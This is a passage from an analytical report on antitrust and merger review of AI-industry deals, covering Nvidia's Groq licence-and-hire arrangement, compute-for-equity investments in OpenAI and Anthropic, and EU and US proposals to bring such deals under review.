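
Under Guideline 8, the agencies may examine a series of acquisitions together if a company has a pattern of buying firms in the same or related businesses. Suppose a firm with 90 percent of a market buys five rivals with 0.4 percent each. Each purchase adds about 72 or 73 points to the HHI, too little to trigger the presumption, but the five together add 363.

Nvidia's deals are harder to treat as a single pattern, because Enfabrica worked on networking, Groq on inference chips and Poolside on AI models. The agencies would have to argue that the deals together strengthened Nvidia's hold on related parts of the business, which again requires evidence beyond market shares. TNW reports that Nvidia has also been in talks with Rebellions, a South Korean designer of inference chips. A deal with Rebellions would make the pattern easier to show, since its products are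 the same kind as Groq's.

Nvidia evidently does not avoid ordinary purchases altogether. On 3 September 2026, it announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share open models, for $12.9 billion, according to Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*. However, Hugging Face does not make chips, so Nvidia may have had less to fear from a review of that purchase than from a review of a Groq purchase.

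### The federal inquiries

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg Television on 16 January 2026 that the agency was starting to examine acqui-hires "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). The law firm Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* adds that Ferguson saw no single rule for deciding when hiring becomes a reportable acquisition. He said the FTC might issue guidance but doubted that formal rulemaking was the best solution.

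In their March letter, Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia why it had not bought Groq outright and whether it had wanted to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They also asked what share of Groq's workforce it had hired and whether other companies could still license the chip designs. The answers would matter in any investigation, but the letter did not legally require Nvidia to provide them.

The Department of Justice had by then opened its own inquiry. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relayed on 9 September a New York Times report that the department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Citing two people familiar with the matter, the Times reported that the inquiry began shortly after the deal and that the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could fine Nvidia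 but was unlikely to try to unwind the deal.

An Nvidia spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". That defends the outcome for entrepreneurs and consumers but does not explain why Nvidia chose a license over a purchase. In its accounts for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia mentioned government inquiries only in general terms and said it did not expect them to materially harm its finances. There was no public sign of a lawsuit or settlement by early December 2026.

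### Evasion or ordinary business?

Companies license technology and hire from competitors every day, usually to the benefit of customers and workers. California, where Nvidia and Groq are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so Groq's engineers could have moved to Nvidia one by one without any deal. If a license followed by a few hires triggered merger review, companies might refuse to license technology to anyone who also wanted to hire their employees.

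Nvidia's accounts make it hard to describe the Groq deal in those terms. Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate, and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and future development of the technology. So about 85 percent of the price was for something other than the existing technology. Under US accounting rules, goodwill arises only when a company acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as a business combination.

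This does not settle the antitrust question, because the accounting test serves a different purpose and a technology can be worth far more than it would cost to recreate. But Nvidia would find it awkward to argue that it had merely bought a license and separately recruited some engineers, because it paid Groq, and employers normally pay the people they recruit.

The evidence that Nvidia wanted to avoid notification is weaker. The structure had other advantages: it spared Nvidia from taking on Groq's cloud service and obligations to customers, and it was fast. Nvidia closed the deal and paid the first $13.0 billion by 25 January, about a month after announcing it. By contrast, the FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned it in 2022, nearly seventeen months after announcing it. Wanting a fast deal does not rule out wanting to avoid notification, because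 a merger review might have taken up much of the time Nvidia saved. The government would need emails or testimony to show which motive mattered most.

Poolside is a harder case for the critics. Poolside said in its letter that it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a large cluster of Nvidia chips, missed the deadline and lost the cluster. If it could no longer afford to develop leading models, Nvidia's offer may have removed little competition and let the staff continue similar work. But failing to fund one cluster does not prove that Poolside had no other future, and Nvidia was valuing the remaining company at $12 billion.

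The government could therefore reasonably argue that the Groq deal was in substance the purchase of a business and still fail to prove evasion or harm to competition. If it won under section 7, the court would have to find a workable remedy. The court could not order engineers to return to Groq, but it might require Nvidia to license the improvements they had made since leaving. That would give Groq or another chipmaker a better chance to compete, though without the people who know the technology best.

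## Compute-for-equity deals between OpenAI and its suppliers

In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment. Amazon and Nvidia, which supply computing power to OpenAI, promised $80 billion of it, and OpenAI agreed at the same time to use far more of their capacity. In a compute-for-equity deal like this, a supplier buys shares in a developer, and the developer buys chips or cloud services from the supplier. The two companies stay separate and mostly sell different things, so the deal barely changes the HHI in any market.

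### From Amazon's investment to Amazon's revenue

Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion and adding $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions, according to Capacity's *OpenAI secures $110bn funding round led by Amazon, Nvidia & Softbank* (2026). Later investors brought the funding round to $122 billion, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At that valuation, $50 billion buys about 5.9 percent of the company.

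OpenAI in turn agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It will use about two gigawatts of capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. AWS also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building AI agents.

Amazon earns revenue as it delivers this capacity. If OpenAI spends the $138 billion evenly over eight years, AWS will receive about $17 billion a year. Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales at an annual rate of $184 billion in the third quarter, so OpenAI's payments would equal about 9 percent of that.

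The $35 billion was conditional on OpenAI either going public or achieving artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). Amazon has since paid it, completing its full $50 billion investment by the end of July, according to company accounts cited in Sina's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026). OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026), but had not gone public. Amazon may have waived the condition, or the filing may have been enough to meet it under the contract.

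The Decoder calls the arrangement circular because OpenAI can spend the money it raises on the companies that provided it. That is fair, but Amazon's investment covers only part of OpenAI's commitment. OpenAI has promised AWS nearly three times what Amazon invested, so it must get at least $88 billion from customers and other investors. Amazon, in turn, must build and power the data centers. At a 30% profit margin, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, Amazon would earn about $41 billion from the contract, most of what it invested, before any gain on its OpenAI shares.

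Amazon could also have used the investment to disguise a discount on its cloud services, by overpaying for OpenAI's shares in exchange for cloud orders. SoftBank's investment in the same round is some evidence against this, because it invested $30 billion at the same valuation without selling OpenAI any cloud services in the deal. However, SoftBank is a partner in the Stargate data center venture, so it has its own interest in OpenAI's growth.

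### Nvidia's investment and AMD's warrants

Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI, worth about 3.5 percent of the company at the round's valuation. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI said it would use three gigawatts of dedicated Nvidia capacity for running models and two gigawatts for training them, but it gave no price. If each gigawatt brought Nvidia $30 billion in sales, all five would bring it $150 billion, five times its investment.

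Nvidia often earns revenue from OpenAI less directly than Amazon does. OpenAI already uses Nvidia chips in data centers run by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It pays these companies for cloud services, and they have paid Nvidia for the chips. An investigator who looked only at OpenAI's direct suppliers could therefore miss much of its dependence on Nvidia.

OpenAI's deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, reversed the direction of the investment by letting the customer buy shares in its supplier. On 6 October 2025, AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy six gigawatts of its chips, beginning with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys more chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

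At $600 a share, the warrants would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt. They therefore work much like a volume rebate, except that AMD's other shareholders pay for it through dilution. The same offer from Nvidia would be much more worrying, because a dominant supplier can use such rebates to stop customers from trying its rivals. AMD is far from dominant, and its offer gives OpenAI a reason to buy from someone other than Nvidia, so this deal probably increases competition in chips.

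US merger law also treats the two directions differently. AMD's shares carry voting rights, so OpenAI may have to notify the agencies when it exercises the warrants. Exercising all of them would give OpenAI about 9 percent of AMD, which is within the 10 percent limit of the exemption for passive investors, but OpenAI would also have to meet the exemption's other conditions.

### Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google

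Anthropic's stock market filings show the link between shares and computing capacity more clearly than anything OpenAI has published. Amazon offered Anthropic $20 billion in April 2026, on top of its initial $5 billion, and had invested $5 billion of the new money by the end of June. The remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity under the companies' commercial contracts, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Google's further funding also depends partly on conditions in compute contracts.

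Anthropic must pay its three main cloud suppliers a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft does not deliver the capacity. The minimums exclude the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for more capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

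The table compares what three suppliers have invested with what the developers have promised to buy from them. The figure for OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft comes from their October 2025 agreement.

| Supplier and developer | Equity investment | Purchase commitment | Purchases per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion | $2.80 |
| Google and Anthropic | About $33 billion | At least $121.3 billion | $3.70 |
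| Amazon and Anthropic | About $18 billion | At least $110 billion | $6.10 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13 billion | $250 billion | $19.20 |

Microsoft has the highest ratio largely because it invested when OpenAI was small, years before OpenAI made the $250 billion commitment. A high ratio therefore does not show that the developer got a bad deal.

Some of the financing never reaches Anthropic as cash. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent on chips, as Rijo found in the exhibits to the first filing. The debt carries 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the amount owed. Amazon can choose to recover its older loans to Anthropic by deducting the sum from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial contracts. Such arrangements make it hard to separate the investment from the supply contract.

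### Suppliers with stakes in both developers

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives the dates of Amazon's payments to Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia announced their first investments in Anthropic together on 18 November 2025.

| Supplier | Investments in OpenAI | Investments in Anthropic | Sources |
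|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15 billion in early 2026, $35 billion by the end of July | $8 billion from 2023 to 2025, $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026 | Sina; EconoTimes |
| Microsoft | $13 billion committed in three rounds from 2019 to 2023, and a share of the October 2024 round | Up to $5 billion announced in November 2025, $1 billion at the listing in November 2026 | The CMA's OpenAI decision; the companies' 2025 announcement; Anthropic's prospectus |
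| Nvidia | A share of the October 2024 round, $30 billion in 2026 | Up to $10 billion announced in November 2025 | The CMA's OpenAI decision; OpenAI; the companies' 2025 announcement |

Google is a large shareholder in Anthropic but has announced no investment in OpenAI. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* describes Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic as nearly identical to its deal with OpenAI two months earlier.

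Some of these shared investors have conflicting interests. Suppose a customer who brings $100 of profit moves from OpenAI to Anthropic. Amazon's share of OpenAI's profit falls by $5.90, but its share of Anthropic's rises by $14.50, so it gains $8.60. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and far less of Anthropic, so it loses most of its $27 share of that profit. If both investors tried to influence the two developers, Amazon would favor Anthropic and Microsoft would favor OpenAI.

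The suppliers also differ from the asset managers in the dispute over airline ticket prices, because they sell the developers an input. An asset manager with shares in two competitors gains if both charge more. Nvidia gains when OpenAI and Anthropic buy more chips, which they do when they compete to build better models or cut prices to attract more users. Its chip business therefore gives it an incentive to favor strong competition between them, which is probably much stronger than the incentive its small stakes give it to favor weak competition.

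This argument does not cover a supplier with stakes in the two leading developers, which may have little reason to help a third, especially when capacity is short. The supplier may also learn both developers' plans, because each has to say in advance how much capacity it will need and when.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The most detailed official study of these partnerships predates the 2026 deals. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without alleging that anyone has broken the law. Its staff published their report on 17 January 2025.

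The FTC staff report found that the cloud companies had obtained substantial equity and some rights to share in the AI developers' revenue. To varying degrees, they also had exclusive rights, some control and a right to be consulted on certain decisions. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud services. By 2026, these spending commitments had grown to several times the investments.

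FTC staff identified three risks, and later events bear on each of them:

- **Access to inputs.** Other developers might find it harder to obtain computing capacity and skilled engineers. By value, the two largest developers now hold about nine-tenths of the computing contracts listed in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). This shows how much capacity they have reserved, but not whether anyone else has had to go without.
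- **Switching costs.** A developer might find it expensive to leave its partner, because of its contract or because its software depends on the partner's chips. OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Microsoft's competitors, so its early dependence was not permanent. But Anthropic's minimum payments would make it costly to leave Google or Amazon before the 2030s.
- **Sensitive information.** A cloud company might learn technical and business secrets that its competitors could not obtain. Anthropic has since acknowledged a similar risk in its prospectus.

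All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, but they disagreed about its conclusions. Lina Khan, then the chair, said such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the factual findings but dissented from the discussion of possible harm to competition, which he considered speculative. Ferguson became chairman three days later.

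Ferguson had a point, because the staff had studied contracts but not measured whether prices rose or other developers lost access to chips. But the staff described the risks as areas to watch and did not claim to have proved harm. An agency that waited for proof might not act until the contracts had already shaped the market.

### Three indices and the contract between them

An analyst would calculate a separate HHI for each layer of the industry. In high-end data center GPUs, Nvidia alone contributes about 8,100 points. In cloud services, Synergy Research Group put Amazon at 29 percent, Microsoft at 20 and Google at 13 in the third quarter of 2025, which gives an HHI of at least 1,410. In AI models, Menlo Ventures' figures for business spending in 2026 give an HHI of a little over 4,000.

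These indices show that a developer has few places to buy advanced chips but more choice among cloud companies, and that its customers have few leading developers to choose from. They do not show which cloud company supplies which developer, because analysts calculate an HHI from each seller's total sales, regardless of the buyer. A contract between Amazon and OpenAI therefore appears only as part of Amazon's cloud sales.

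Suppose the cloud market is worth $600 billion a year, with Amazon at 30 percent and Oracle at 5 percent. If OpenAI moves $18 billion of annual spending from Oracle to Amazon, their shares become 33 and 2 percent, and the HHI rises by 168 points. The increase would be the same whether Amazon owned half of OpenAI or none of it.

The HHI can fall even as the tie between a chip supplier and an AI lab gets stronger. If AMD's warrants led OpenAI to buy enough chips to raise AMD's market share from 5 to 10 percent and lower Nvidia's from 90 to 85, the two chipmakers' combined contribution to the index would drop from 8,125 to 7,325. The drop would correctly reflect more competition in chips but would not show that OpenAI had become a potential owner of one of its suppliers.

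The modified HHI helps only where an investor and a developer sell the same thing. Amazon sells its own models, but they account for at most 5 percent of business spending in Menlo's data, against 31 percent for OpenAI's. A silent 5.9 percent stake therefore adds no more than 9 points to the index. Most of Amazon's gain from OpenAI's growth comes through AWS, which the modified index also leaves out.

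### Measuring dependence on investors

A more direct measure is the share of its computing capacity that a developer buys from its own shareholders. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts. Two shareholders, Microsoft with $250 billion and Amazon with $138 billion, account for 53 percent of that total. Oracle has about $300 billion in contracts but is not among OpenAI's announced investors.

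For Anthropic, the result depends heavily on which contracts an analyst includes. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes the total of $895.4 billion from the amended filing, while AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion and marks $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable.

| Developer and contracts counted | Total | From Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Share bought from these investors |
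|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all signed contracts | $730.4 billion | $388 billion | 53% |
| Anthropic, all commitments in its filing | $895.4 billion | $276.2 billion | 31% |
| Anthropic, AIStockWire's count | $671.5 billion | $276.2 billion | 41% |
| Anthropic, non-cancelable contracts only | $441.7 billion | $276.2 billion | 63% |

The last row is the best guide to which suppliers Anthropic can't easily leave, and the second row is a better guide to where it plans to buy. No similar comparison is possible for OpenAI because most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. All these figures describe multi-year commitments, so they don't show where either company bought its computing capacity last month.

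The measure also understates dependence on Nvidia. Oracle uses Nvidia chips to serve OpenAI, so some of what OpenAI pays Oracle goes indirectly to Nvidia, which is also an OpenAI shareholder. Counting all of Oracle's contract as investor-linked would raise OpenAI's figure from 53 to 94 percent. That is too high, because much of the money pays for buildings, electricity and Oracle's profit, but the 41-point difference is the most that the direct figure could miss from this contract.

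A simple share also treats a supplier with 1 percent of a developer's equity the same as one with 27 percent. An analyst can correct this by multiplying each supplier's share of the developer's purchases by its share of the developer's equity, then adding the results. The total is the average stake that suppliers hold in the developer, weighted by purchases. For OpenAI, it is about 10 percent, with Microsoft contributing 0.34 × 27 = 9.2 and Amazon 0.19 × 5.9 = 1.1. For Anthropic, using the full $895.4 billion, it is under 4 percent.

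The HHI can also measure how concentrated a developer's suppliers are, whether or not they own shares in it. Adding up the squares of each supplier's percentage share of OpenAI's contracts gives about 3,200, down from 10,000 when OpenAI had to buy everything from Microsoft. By this measure, OpenAI now depends much less on any one supplier, although investors still provide more than half of its contracted capacity.

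Anthropic's spending shows why both kinds of measure are necessary. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which sells competing models. Either company can cancel the deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Zinner reports that the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore soon pay SpaceXAI more than the combined minimum it owes its three cloud investors, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Sean estimates at an average of about $34 billion a year. A measure limited to shareholders would miss the payments to SpaceXAI.

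European competition law already uses a ratio of this kind for ordinary supply contracts. It treats a buyer's obligation to get more than 80 percent of its needs from one supplier much like a promise not to buy from that supplier's competitors. Microsoft's exclusive contract with OpenAI would once have exceeded that level, but Microsoft now accounts for only 34 percent of OpenAI's commitments. Nobody has established what level of dependence on shareholders would harm competition, so an agency could use these ratios to decide which deals to examine, but not to presume that a deal is unlawful.

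Agencies would probably have to demand the data from the companies. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships, only four of which were named in both sets of documents. Alphabet refers to Anthropic, its customer, only as "a private company". The prospectus leaves Amazon and Google out of its sections on major shareholders and related parties because their shares have no votes, which also exempts their purchases from US premerger notification.

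### Scarce capital, shared risk and dependence

The companies' best argument is that few other investors could pay for this much computing capacity. OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion more than it takes in by 2030, according to The Decoder. Amazon and Nvidia provided about two-thirds of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. A smaller round might have slowed OpenAI's growth and weakened its competition with Google and Anthropic. The argument is less convincing for Anthropic now that it can raise money on the stock market.

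Long contracts also save money. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Partly as a result, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. But a developer can sign a long contract without selling shares to the supplier.

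Shares matter more for risk, because a cloud company that builds data centers for one developer could lose a great deal if that developer fails. A promise of minimum payments is worth little if the developer has no money. By investing, the supplier helps keep its customer solvent and shares in the gains if the customer succeeds. But if demand for AI falls sharply, Amazon's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would lose value just as their cloud contracts became harder to collect. Anthropic's contract alone equals about 19 percent of the orders that AWS has yet to deliver.

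The largest suppliers would still be in a stronger position than the developers in a dispute. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 4.1 percent of Alphabet's revenue, 2.1 percent of Microsoft's and 1.5 percent of Amazon's. Anthropic spent about 58 percent of its own third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. Ending one of these deals would therefore hurt Anthropic far more than the supplier.

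Having several suppliers limits this danger. Anthropic (2026) says it trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia and can match each task to the chip that suits it best. OpenAI has gone from one cloud supplier to several. Both companies could therefore move some work elsewhere if an investor raised its prices, but they could not move all of it quickly, because spare capacity is scarce and they would still owe the minimum payments.

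Smaller developers have fewer options, and there is much less public information about them. Poolside seems to have lost its Nvidia cluster because it was short of money, not because a supplier refused to serve it, but the two can be hard to tell apart when the chip supplier is also one of the industry's largest investors. An agency could compare the prices, delivery dates and payment terms that suppliers offer to developers they partly own with those they offer to others. If the others got worse terms for similar orders, that would be evidence of foreclosure, even if the HHI had not changed in any layer.

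## Proposals to bring these deals under review

Under the European Commission's new merger guidelines, Google could still buy another non-voting stake in Anthropic without having to notify the deal. *The Draft EU Merger Guidelines* (2026), a commentary on the April draft by the law firm BCLP, says the guidelines "do not (and cannot)" change the legal tests or which deals must be notified. Business Quarter's *Europe overhauls its corporate merger guidelines* (2026) reports that the text the Commission adopted on 7 December also leaves the legal framework of the EU Merger Regulation unchanged.

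Some European authorities can already call in small deals for review, review expensive ones or require the largest platforms to report theirs. The European Commission once planned to review minority stakes too, but dropped the plan. Each of these tools would cover some AI deals but not others.

### What the new guidelines add

EUbusiness lists new guidance on foreclosure, innovation and, for the first time, "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a smaller rival to shut down its product. It gives no details on minority stakes, so the rules described here come from the April draft.

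Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a non-controlling stake of 5 percent or more can by itself support a finding that a merger harms competition. Google's 13.3 percent of Anthropic would be well above that threshold if the threshold covers non-voting shares. Amazon's 5.9 percent of OpenAI would be just above it, and Nvidia's 3.5 percent would be below it.

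However, the Commission can consider such a stake only as part of a merger that it already has the power to review. When the Dutch investor Prosus bought the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway in 2025, the Commission required it to sell down its stake of about 27 percent in a competitor, Delivery Hero. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* cites this case as a source for the draft. Similarly, officials could examine how Google's Anthropic shares would affect competition if Google notified a purchase of the French developer Mistral, but not if it only bought more Anthropic shares.

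The draft also covers ties other than shares. Eduskunta (2026), a document on the website of Finland's parliament, lists "non-structural links" among the subjects of new guidance. Houthoff adds that officials may examine access to competitors' secrets in any type of merger. These passages could help officials assess a cloud supplier's knowledge of a developer's plans, but again only in a notifiable merger.

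"Entrenchment" describes the largest AI deals better than "killer acquisition" does, because the buyers used what they obtained. Microsoft put Inflection's staff to work on Copilot, and Nvidia built a processor from Groq's technology. The draft makes entrenchment a separate type of harm, which occurs when a dominant firm gains assets that raise barriers to entry or expansion. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”* explains that the assets may be products, services or capabilities, and that officials pay particular attention to those that are "unique, scarce, or otherwise strategically important for competition". An outright purchase of Groq would be an obvious candidate for entrenchment, given Nvidia's position in chips and Groq's specialized engineers.

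Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) criticizes this theory for lacking a clear limit. The Commission developed it in 2023 to block Booking's purchase of the flight-booking company eTraveli. Booking appealed, and the EU's General Court had not ruled as of May 2026. Cleary has represented Google in EU antitrust cases, so it is not neutral, but the criticism is reasonable. Almost any useful purchase makes a dominant firm somewhat harder to challenge, and the Commission must show the effect is significant.

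The draft also gives companies more room to defend a merger. They can present a "theory of benefit" from the start, for example that a supplier's money will let a start-up build better models. Cleary points out that the Commission has never cleared a harmful merger because of its benefits. According to Europa Press, Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said at the adoption that promises are not enough and benefits must be verifiable. A developer would therefore need evidence that it could not have raised the money, or bought the computing capacity, without the merger.

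### Who can use the innovation shield

The draft's innovation shield for purchases of small start-ups depends on future overlaps as well as current ones, so a buyer can lose it if either party is likely to enter a market or line of research close to the other's. When a start-up's research project overlaps with the buyer's existing business, the shield applies only if their market share is no more than 40 percent and at least three comparable independent projects remain.

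A smaller buyer can qualify without meeting those conditions if it is neither the largest firm in the market nor a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. AMD, for example, might use this exception to buy a start-up developing an inference chip. Wolters Kluwer criticizes the Commission for not extending the exception to overlaps between two research projects, arguing that helping a smaller firm at an early stage could do more for innovation.

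Lawyers disagreed about whether the draft let gatekeepers use the shield. Wolters Kluwer thought they could if they met the ordinary conditions, while Skadden, in *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026), thought they were excluded altogether. Oren (2026), in *EU rewrites merger rules to build global corporate champions*, reports that the adopted shield does not cover purchases by dominant digital platforms, including Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. That supports Skadden's reading, though the wording of the final guidelines would be better evidence than a press report.

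Oren's list omits Nvidia, but the draft's shield usually wouldn't cover the company anyway because of its share of the data center GPU market. The 40 percent limit also applies to purchases across related markets, such as chips and AI models.

Wolters Kluwer argues that excluding large platforms from the shield may protect incumbents. Large platforms often enter each other's markets and compete hard there, and the exclusion makes it harder for them to do so by buying start-ups. Microsoft's purchase of a small search company, for example, could put more pressure on Google. The Commission can still approve such a purchase after an ordinary assessment, but the buyer would not have the assurance that the shield provides.

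### Italy's call-in power and Run:ai

A call-in power lets an authority require companies to notify a deal that falls below its usual thresholds. Italy, Ireland, Denmark and several other EU countries have one. These powers became more important after the *Illumina-Grail* judgment tied referrals to an authority's own powers.

Since 2022, Italy's competition authority has had the power to review deals that fall below its notification thresholds. It can do so up to six months after a deal closes if it sees concrete risks to competition in Italy. The companies must also meet a turnover condition, but a very large buyer can satisfy it through its worldwide sales, even if the target's sales are small.

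Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai tested this approach. Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, made software that shares a company's GPUs among computing jobs. Nvidia announced the purchase in April 2024 at a reported price of about $700 million. The deal was too small for automatic EU review, but Italy called it in and referred it to the Commission, which accepted the case on 31 October.

The Commission considered Nvidia likely to be dominant in data center GPUs. It asked whether Nvidia could make its chips work less well with competing software, or make Run:ai's software work less well with competing chips. It found that customers had alternatives to Run:ai and cleared the deal without conditions on 20 December. The change in HHI would have given almost no information about this compatibility question.

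Nvidia has challenged the referral before the General Court, arguing that a discretionary call-in brings back the uncertainty the Court of Justice rejected in *Illumina-Grail*. The cases differ because Italy had a call-in power under its own law, with published conditions. But a company still cannot tell in advance whether officials will use that power.

A call-in power like Italy's could cover a license combined with hiring if officials considered the staff and technology a business, as the Commission did with Inflection. If the Netherlands had had such a power in 2024, its referral request to the Commission might have stood. The power would not cover a non-voting stake or a supply contract with equity unless the investor gained control, because it removes the turnover threshold but not the control test. Lawmakers could combine a call-in power with a test that requires less influence than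 control, but the Commission could still accept a referral only if the deal gave someone control.

### Paying a high price for a small company

Germany and Austria introduced deal-value thresholds in 2017. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 had shown that a company with very little revenue could be worth $19 billion. The threshold is €400 million in Germany and €200 million in Austria. Both countries also set turnover conditions and require the target to have significant local operations.

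These thresholds can cover expensive license-and-hire deals if the start-up has enough local business. Inflection did not have enough in Germany. Nvidia's $17 billion deal with Groq is far above the threshold, so the result would depend on Groq's activity in Germany.

The thresholds could also cover some non-voting stakes. German law treats the purchase of 25 percent of a company's capital as a merger even if the shares carry no votes. Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale AI passes that test, and the price was high enough to meet the value threshold, so review would depend on how much business Scale did in Germany. Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic are below 25 percent, so an authority would have to show that the investor had gained competitively significant influence in some other way, which is difficult without votes or board seats.

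The law's minimum price for notification applies only to acquisitions, so an ordinary purchase of cloud capacity does not become notifiable just because it is worth billions of dollars. If the supplier also buys 6 percent of the developer, its stake is still well below the 25 percent level.

### Reporting by large platforms

Under Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital businesses, however small. They must describe the target's activities, turnover and users, and explain the reasons for the deal. The Commission passes the information to national authorities, which may then ask the Commission to review the deal.

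Microsoft would have to report another deal like Inflection if the Commission still considered it a merger, but the report would not automatically lead to a review. Since *Illumina-Grail*, a national authority can refer a reported deal to the Commission only if it has the power to review the deal itself. The reporting duty is therefore most useful where a country also has a call-in power.

Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act uses the same control test as the EU Merger Regulation. Google can therefore increase its non-voting stake in Anthropic without reporting it, and Amazon can also increase its shareholding in OpenAI and expand its cloud contracts with the company without reporting either. Nvidia would not have to report even a full takeover under Article 14 because it is not a gatekeeper.

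The UK has a broader reporting duty for companies the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status", including Google. They must report a purchase of at least £25 million that takes them to 15 percent of the shares or votes in a company with UK business. Google's current stake in Anthropic is a little below 15 percent.

### The 2014 plan for minority stakes

The European Commission came closest to bringing non-controlling stakes under merger review in July 2014. The staff paper for its *Towards more effective EU merger control* (2014) has a chapter on why merger rules should apply to them. Ryanair, for example, kept almost 30 percent of its competitor Aer Lingus after the Commission blocked its takeover bid. The Commission could not make Ryanair sell the shares because they did not give Ryanair control. British authorities, using the material influence test, ordered Ryanair to cut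 the stake to 5 percent.

Under the plan, companies that met the turnover thresholds would have sent the Commission a short notice of certain stakes in competitors, suppliers or customers. A stake of 20 percent would have been enough on its own. A stake between 5 and 20 percent would have counted only if it came with an additional right, such as a board seat or access to sensitive information. The companies would have had to wait 15 working days before closing, and the Commission could have opened a full review.

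This proposal fits the AI stakes better than any other European one. It would have covered Microsoft's 27 percent of OpenAI and Meta's 49 percent of Scale if the turnover thresholds were met. Whether it covered Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic would have depended on the two companies' additional rights. Anthropic has acknowledged that cloud providers can see some of its commercial terms, but the Commission might have counted that access only if it came with the shares rather than from a separate supply contract.

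The turnover thresholds would still have excluded the earliest investments. Anthropic had little revenue when Google and Amazon first invested in 2023, although it might have met them by 2026. The plan also would not have covered license-and-hire deals or supply contracts that did not include a stake.

Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, shelved the idea of reviewing minority stakes in 2016. Businesses had objected to the paperwork, and she said the burden might be out of proportion to the problem. That was a fair judgment when harmful minority stakes seemed rare. A new version could apply only to investments above, say, €1 billion, which would cover the largest AI stakes and exempt most investors.

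### American proposals

The US agencies opened a consultation in 2026 on a new notification form after a Texas court struck down the previous one. A better form could show more about the supply contracts and shareholdings of companies that file, but Google would still not have to file for non-voting shares, which only Congress could bring under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act.

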